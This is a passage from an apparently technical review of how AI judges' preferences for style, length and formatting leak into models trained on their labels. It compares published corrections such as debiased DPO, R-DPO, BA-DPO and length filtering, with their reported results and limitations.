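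The experiments differ in other ways too. The SFT students began as pre-trained models and learned how to answer questions entirely from their teacher. Before DPO, Li and colleagues had trained the model on human-written answers, so both DPO students started with the same style. In the labelling prompt, they also told the judges to work out their own answer first and to ignore length, which may have reduced the bias in the verdicts. Li and colleagues don't specify which model wrote the answers in the pairs. If the student wrote them, the answers probably varied less in style than answers from several models would.

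The small scores are also uncertain. When Li and colleagues reworded the evaluation prompt, the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Llama, a pair with no clear leakage, rose from −1.5% to 4.5%. DPO's 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2 could therefore be noise, and its 7.7% on Arena-Hard is only moderate evidence of leakage. The same rewording raised the SFT score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%, so the exact ratio between the methods is unreliable, but the gap between them is too large to be explained by wording.

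A weak effect here is compatible with DPO's strong effect on signatures, where thousands of pairs offered a direct choice between names. A judge's overall style is spread across many small features, and two answers may hardly differ in any of them.

Besides a preference for visible features, a judge's verdicts can pass on a trait unrelated to the content of the answers, as Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*.

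### Judges trained on another judge's verdicts

Some developers replace an expensive judge with a small open model trained to imitate it. If the small judge learns the large one's self-preference, it can add that bias to labels for pairs the large judge never saw. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by training Mistral 7B on GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations. For comparison, they trained another copy on GPT-3.5's verdicts and explanations for the same pairs.

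Researchers tested two versions of Mistral, one trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts and one on GPT-4's, on pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer after being told to include errors or go off topic. Mistral identified the better answer in 32.2% of these pairs before the training, 26.9% after learning from GPT-3.5, and 18.2% after learning from GPT-4. On ordinary pairs from a standard benchmark, training on GPT-4's verdicts raised its accuracy from 57.1% to 70.0%, so a developer who checked only those pairs would have missed the decline.

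Judge training with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 made Mistral easier to fool with these answers. Mistral lost 8.7 points more after GPT-4's training than after GPT-3.5's, and this difference is better evidence of a bias towards GPT-4 in particular than the total loss.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the verdicts or the explanations carried the bias by keeping only the pairs on which both teachers had given the same verdict. The gap between the two trained judges shrank from 8.7 to 5.0 points, and they concluded that both verdicts and explanations contribute. But with a second training dataset, the same filtering widened the gap from 6.1 to 7.3 points, which gives no sign that the verdicts mattered. The evidence for the explanations is stronger, since a gap remained in both datasets when the verdicts were identical. This resembles the difference between SFT and DPO, where text also carried much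 of the judge's taste.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the bias can reach a second, small judge. It doesn't show how much of the bias would reach a chat model trained on that judge's labels, because they didn't train one.

### Why the inherited style is hard to see

Li and colleagues asked judges whether single answers came from their students, and then which of two answers did. The judges did no better than guessing, with accuracy ranging from 29.8% to 53.2%. Recognizing the text as similar to their own therefore may not explain why judges favour their students. Asking a judge whether an answer came from its student is also not a useful check for a conflict of interest.

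The students had recognizable styles, however. A small classifier based on BERT, a much older language model, identified with 82.4% accuracy which of the three students had written an answer, compared with 33% for guessing. The judges' verdicts depended on features of the answers that the judges couldn't use to tell which student wrote them.

To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. Because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available, they used Gemini 2.0 as the judge. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting targeted style, 9.8% for format and 11.2% for wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% for style or format, and barely changed for wording. Any rewriting by a single model makes the answers more alike, so the figures don't isolate the effect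 of each feature. They suggest that surface features account for part of the leakage, and that some leakage remains when those features are removed.

Leakage is particularly easy to miss when the model that supplied the training data also scores the result. Suppose a developer compares GPT-4o and Gemini as sources of training data by evaluating the two Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2. Each judge favors the student trained on its own data, scoring the style it passed on as an improvement. GPT-4o's student wins 55.1% to 44.9% when GPT-4o is the judge, and Gemini's student wins 63.2% to 36.8% when Gemini is the judge.

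Leakage also affects comparisons between training methods. A student trained on a judge's answers gains more from leakage than one trained only on the judge's verdicts, so evaluation by the same judge favours SFT over DPO. This may have inflated the SFT results in Sharma and colleagues' comparison.

Public leaderboards may have the same problem, but the evidence is weak. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on outputs of OpenAI models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. Four models are too few to separate the effect of leakage from the many other differences between the two rankings.

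Evaluating with a model from another company helps only if its preferences differ from those of the original judge. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 come from different developers, yet their evaluations of each other's students were almost identical. If this is due to a shared preference for the same style, using Llama to check a model trained on GPT-4o's data would miss that bias.

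## Removing the bias from labels, pairs or the loss

A developer who can't find an unbiased judge can still correct the judge's labels, drop some of the pairs, or change the DPO loss. Each correction also tests a possible cause of a bias. For example, if changing only the labels makes a model's answers shorter, the labels must have been part of the reason they were long.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

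Adding 1,000 human labels to 100,000 AI labels barely changes the average verdict. Debiased DPO, a method by Xia and colleagues, uses the human labels differently. People label a small sample of pairs, the AI judge labels the same pairs, and the comparison gives an estimate of how far the judge's errors distort the loss. Training then subtracts that distortion:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI label only}} \ell_i(a_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both labels}} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(a_i) - \ell_i(h_i)\big]$$

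Here $\ell_i(a_i)$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$ with the AI judge's label, and $\ell_i(h_i)$ is the loss with the human label. There are $N$ pairs with only an AI label and $n$ pairs with both. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for differences between the two sets of answers and equals 1 if both sets come from the same source.

The bracket is zero when the person and the judge agree. When they disagree, it equals the implicit reward of the person's choice minus that of the judge's choice, so subtracting it pushes the model towards the person's choice. Suppose the judge picks the Markdown version of an answer 73% of the time and people pick it 50% of the time. If $u$ is the difference in implicit reward between the two versions, the average push towards Markdown is proportional to

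$$\underbrace{0.73 - \sigma(u)}_{\text{judge's labels}} + \underbrace{0.50 - 0.73}_{\text{correction}} = 0.50 - \sigma(u)$$

Human labels alone would give the same push. This push is zero at the start of training, so nothing pushes the model to use Markdown more or less often.

This method is more precise than training on the human labels alone. Xia and colleagues prove a bound in which the error from the human sample shrinks as the judge agrees with people more often. If the two disagree on 10% of pairs, the sample gives roughly the same precision as ten times as many human labels used alone. But the method is no more precise for a feature that people don't care about. In the Markdown example, people choose at random, so the judge's verdicts don't help to predict theirs. With 1,000 such pairs and a beta of 0.1, chance would typically leave the ideal model using Markdown about 30% or 70%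 of the time, which is slightly worse than with the human labels alone.

The table shows win rates, and all methods in the same row are compared against the same baseline. In each test, a fifth of the pairs had a correct label as well as an AI label.

| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
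| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In the first three rows, debiased DPO closed 77% to 92% of the gap between mixed and correct labels, but those rows used randomly flipped labels instead of a real judge's verdicts. The last row is more realistic because the small model Qwen3 1.7B was the judge, and the larger Qwen3 30B stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs, and the correction closed 60% of the gap. Qwen3 30B also scored the final answers, so the result shows that the trained model moved closer to Qwen3 30B's preferences. Win rates don't measure whether a preference for length or Markdown became weaker.

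The human sample in these tests came from the same pool as the rest of the data, so the weights weren't needed. A developer who reuses an old human dataset would need them, and they can become extreme. If one model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than another model does, the answer's weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. A few pairs could then dominate the correction. The theory rules this out by assuming that the weights are bounded.

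Debiased DPO also takes human labels as the target, so it doesn't remove any bias that people share with the judge. Suppose people pick the Markdown version 60% of the time rather than 50%. With a beta of 0.1, a perfect correction would only lower the ideal model's use of Markdown from 99.995% to 98%.

### Filtering pairs by length

Another approach keeps the labels but removes the pairs in which a surface feature differs most. *Olmo 3* does this for length in the preference data for its Instruct models. That data combines two main kinds of pair. In one, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. In the other, GPT-4.1 judges answers from several models.

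The first version of the GPT-judged data used a better judge and better writers than the team's previous dataset, but gave worse results. The team suspects that all the answers were so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. They then made sure that weak models wrote some of the answers to every prompt, and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. This gave better results than the older data, and combining both kinds of pair worked better than either alone.

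Response pairs that differ more in quality can also differ more in length. Before filtering, a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs had length gaps above 538 tokens, and a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs had gaps above 564. For ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, the team kept only pairs with a gap of at most 100 tokens. They didn't apply the limit to other data, because longer answers help with reasoning tasks.

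The team tried several limits and chose between the resulting models by benchmark scores, answer length and informal testing. Filtering shortened answers and lowered some scores after DPO, but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. The shorter answers may themselves explain some of the drop, since the team notes that scores on mathematics benchmarks such as MATH and AIME rise with answer length. The shorter answers also suggest that length gaps in the data make models long-winded, though the removed pairs may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

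In theory, this kind of filter slows the learning of a length preference but doesn't remove it. If each extra token adds a fixed amount to the reward, the longer answer still wins slightly too often in the remaining pairs. With enough data, DPO would learn the same bonus per token as it would without the filter, and the ideal model would write answers just as long. But the initial push towards length grows roughly with the square of the length gap between the two answers, so a pair with a 500-token gap contributes about 25 times as much as one with a 100-token gap. Since DPO training usually stops well short of the ideal, removing the pairs with the largest gaps can still make the learned length preference much weaker.

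A stricter filter could keep as many pairs in which the shorter answer won as pairs in which the longer one won. This would remove the overall association between length and winning, including any part that exists because better answers need more words.

### Adding a length penalty

Park and colleagues corrected the loss instead. They started from the RLHF objective, subtracted a penalty $\alpha$ for every token, and repeated the derivation of DPO. The result, known as R-DPO, has one extra term:

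$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

Now $u$ is the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected answer, and $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. If $\alpha$ is 0.005 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 0.5. The formula then gives the recorded verdict a probability of 62% before training begins, so the model learns less from the pair. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the probability starts at 38% and the model learns more from it.

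Park and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge in their experiments. Penalized models with a small beta had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO models whose answers were about as long.

Their experiments also suggest that a direct preference for length is not the only cause of longer answers. By the rough estimate in the earlier discussion of length, the labels in the dialogue data add about 0.0007 of reward per token. Park and colleagues used a penalty of 0.01, about 14 times as large, which should have made answers shorter than before training, but answers became slightly longer. The remaining growth could come from a preference for content that takes more words, or from the loss itself.

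### Learning the size of the correction

In R-DPO, the developer has to choose the penalty. Ferrara and colleagues proposed a method that learns the size of the correction and works for any feature that a program can detect. They call it bias-adjusted DPO, or BA-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u + \theta\,[f(y_w) - f(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

As before, $f(y)$ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The bias $\theta$ is a single number that training adjusts along with the model and the developer discards afterwards. If raters choose the Markdown version of an answer 73% of the time, a $\theta$ of 1 predicts their votes without a change in the model. A more detailed version adds a separate deviation for each rater but produces nearly the same model.

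Votes don't distinguish a bias that raters share from real quality, so either $\theta$ or the model can learn the bias, depending on which learns faster. Ferrara and colleagues gave $\theta$ a far higher learning rate than the model. When they quadrupled the model's learning rate in a LoRA run, the share of the bias that BA-DPO removed fell from 93% to 72% for woman-coded names and from 84% to 55% for black-coded names. Another version, with a separate bias for each of MultiPref's 227 raters and no shared component, removed only 17% of the added length, because each bias was learned from one rater's votes and changed too slowly.

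With suitable settings, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift in the signature experiment. The probability of woman-coded names was 55% in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 49% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with more than 96% after plain DPO. With signatures removed, a separate reward model scored the responses about as high as those after plain DPO. However, the test favours BA-DPO because the simulated raters voted by the same formula that BA-DPO assumes.

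### Three corrections on the same human labels

The comparison on MultiPref used labels from real raters. It also included SamPO, the method from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. SamPO samples only as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one has.

The "length gap" in the table indicates how far the model has learned the raters' preference for length. It is how many percentage points more often the implicit reward predicted the raters' choices when only one answer was long.

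| Method | Tokens, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Length gap | Tokens, Llama 3.1 8B | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | +13 | 378 | +9 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | +2 | 344 | +3 |
| R-DPO (α = 0.005) | 311 | −4 | 317 | −4 |
| SamPO | 421 | +9 | 383 | +6 |

R-DPO removed 77% of the length that DPO had added in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one, while BA-DPO removed about half. However, R-DPO's gap became negative, and Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the method reversed the bias, making the models favour shorter answers.

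The problem may be the size of the penalty rather than the method. Plain DPO is R-DPO with a penalty of zero, so one can interpolate between its results and those at 0.005. If the effect is roughly proportional to the penalty, the gap would reach zero at about 0.004 in both models, with answers of about 329 and 335 tokens. That is close to BA-DPO's result. With careful tuning, R-DPO might therefore do as well as BA-DPO on length, but BA-DPO finds a suitable value automatically and can also correct for other features.

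SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, but the difference was clear only in the smaller model. Training that model with SamPO also moved it further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.044 per token against 0.033 for DPO, which may explain some of the extra length.

A gap of zero isn't necessarily the right target. Longer answers are sometimes better, and a model that responded only to quality might predict choices more accurately in pairs with a clear difference in length. If every win by a longer answer counted as bias, $\theta$ would be 0.99. With BA-DPO, $\theta$ ended at about 0.8 in the smaller model and 0.7 in the larger one, and the rest counted as quality. That split can't be confirmed from the votes, or from quality scores, because the reward model used as a judge ranked the larger models' answers almost exactly by length.

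### When another feature takes over

Correcting for one surface feature can increase the bias toward another. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Surface features tend to occur together, and each may partly indicate quality, so when training no longer rewards one, it may favour another more strongly.

In their reinforcement learning experiment, a length penalty cut the average length from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 56% to 41%. One plausible reason for the higher confidence is that hedging takes extra words, so penalizing length discourages it. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

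The evidence from offline training is weaker. Ferrara and colleagues trained the 0.5B model with R-DPO's published penalty of 0.02, four times the value in the table. Answers fell sharply to 138 tokens, and 70% contained Markdown, compared with 62% after plain DPO. They interpret this as pressure shifting from length to formatting.

But the run had failed more generally, and its answers scored lower than the reference model's. When only one answer in a pair was long, the implicit reward matched the raters' choice 29% of the time, about as often as always picking the shorter answer would. The Markdown rate is also uncertain because the researchers adjusted it to the reference model's distribution of lengths, and few of these short answers can have been long enough to fall in the longer part of that distribution. With the milder penalty, the same model's Markdown rate was 63%, so there was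 no clear substitution.

An uncorrected bias can also weaken the correction of another, which was clearer in the signature experiment. In one run, Ferrara and colleagues set BA-DPO to correct the bias towards woman-coded names but not the one towards black-coded names. The model still gave black-coded names a probability of 98.6%, and BA-DPO removed only 28% of the shift towards woman-coded names, compared with about 90% when it corrected both biases. A model that concentrates on black women's names favours both groups. Unlike in bias substitution, the uncorrected bias didn't grow.

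Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution. In their proof, the reward, the correction and the test answers stay the same, and only the reference model changes. Four different reference models lead to four outcomes:

- a successful correction
- an improvement that also changes another surface feature
- bias substitution
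- an overcorrection that makes answers worse

Every score on the test set is the same in all four cases, even if the test includes the true quality of each answer. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to compare what the model writes with and without the correction, and measure the quality of the text and other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and trying more than one reference model. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reports enough to establish that the correction succeeded.

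The length gap in the MultiPref comparison is also computed on a fixed set of answers, so a value near zero doesn't show that the model's own answers are free of the bias or that no other feature changed.

Combining different prompts in one statistic can also hide a failure. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five now gave longer answers lower scores, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

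### Deciding what counts as bias

All of these methods require deciding what an unbiased model would do. In BA-DPO, the developer chooses which features to correct, and by default the corrected model should use them as often as the reference model did. On MultiPref, the reference model had already learned from the answers that most raters chose, and had probably picked up some of their preference for long answers. The default treats that learned preference as unbiased.

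A developer can choose a target rate instead. Ferrara and colleagues tried this on the 0.5B model that DPO had trained to sign with woman-coded and black-coded names almost every time. Without new labels, they trained it further on its own answers, signed with different names, and added a fixed offset to the loss to move the rates towards 50%. Over three runs, the probability of signing with a woman-coded name averaged 50%, and with a black-coded name 47%.

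Even then, 69% of the signatures that one of the models actually produced were black women's names, because the sampling settings favoured names with common beginnings. The developer would have to decide whether to balance the model's probabilities or the names that users see. For length and Markdown, there is no obvious target rate.

A different aim is to preserve the variety of people's preferences. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, had GPT-4o infer which features, such as conciseness or vividness, had decided each human verdict. They assigned these features to new prompts in the same proportions and told the model in written instructions which ones to aim for. Over several rounds of training, this kept the mix of features closer to the original than ordinary iterative DPO did and limited the growth in answer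 length. The model generated new answers in each round, so the result may not carry over to a fixed dataset. The method also uses the raters' mix of preferences as its standard, including any bias they share.

Ferrara and colleagues say the people affected should help decide which features count as bias. They also suggest that a small set of votes from raters known to be unbiased could replace a chosen target. But to identify those raters, someone would first have to decide how much a heading or an extra paragraph is worth.
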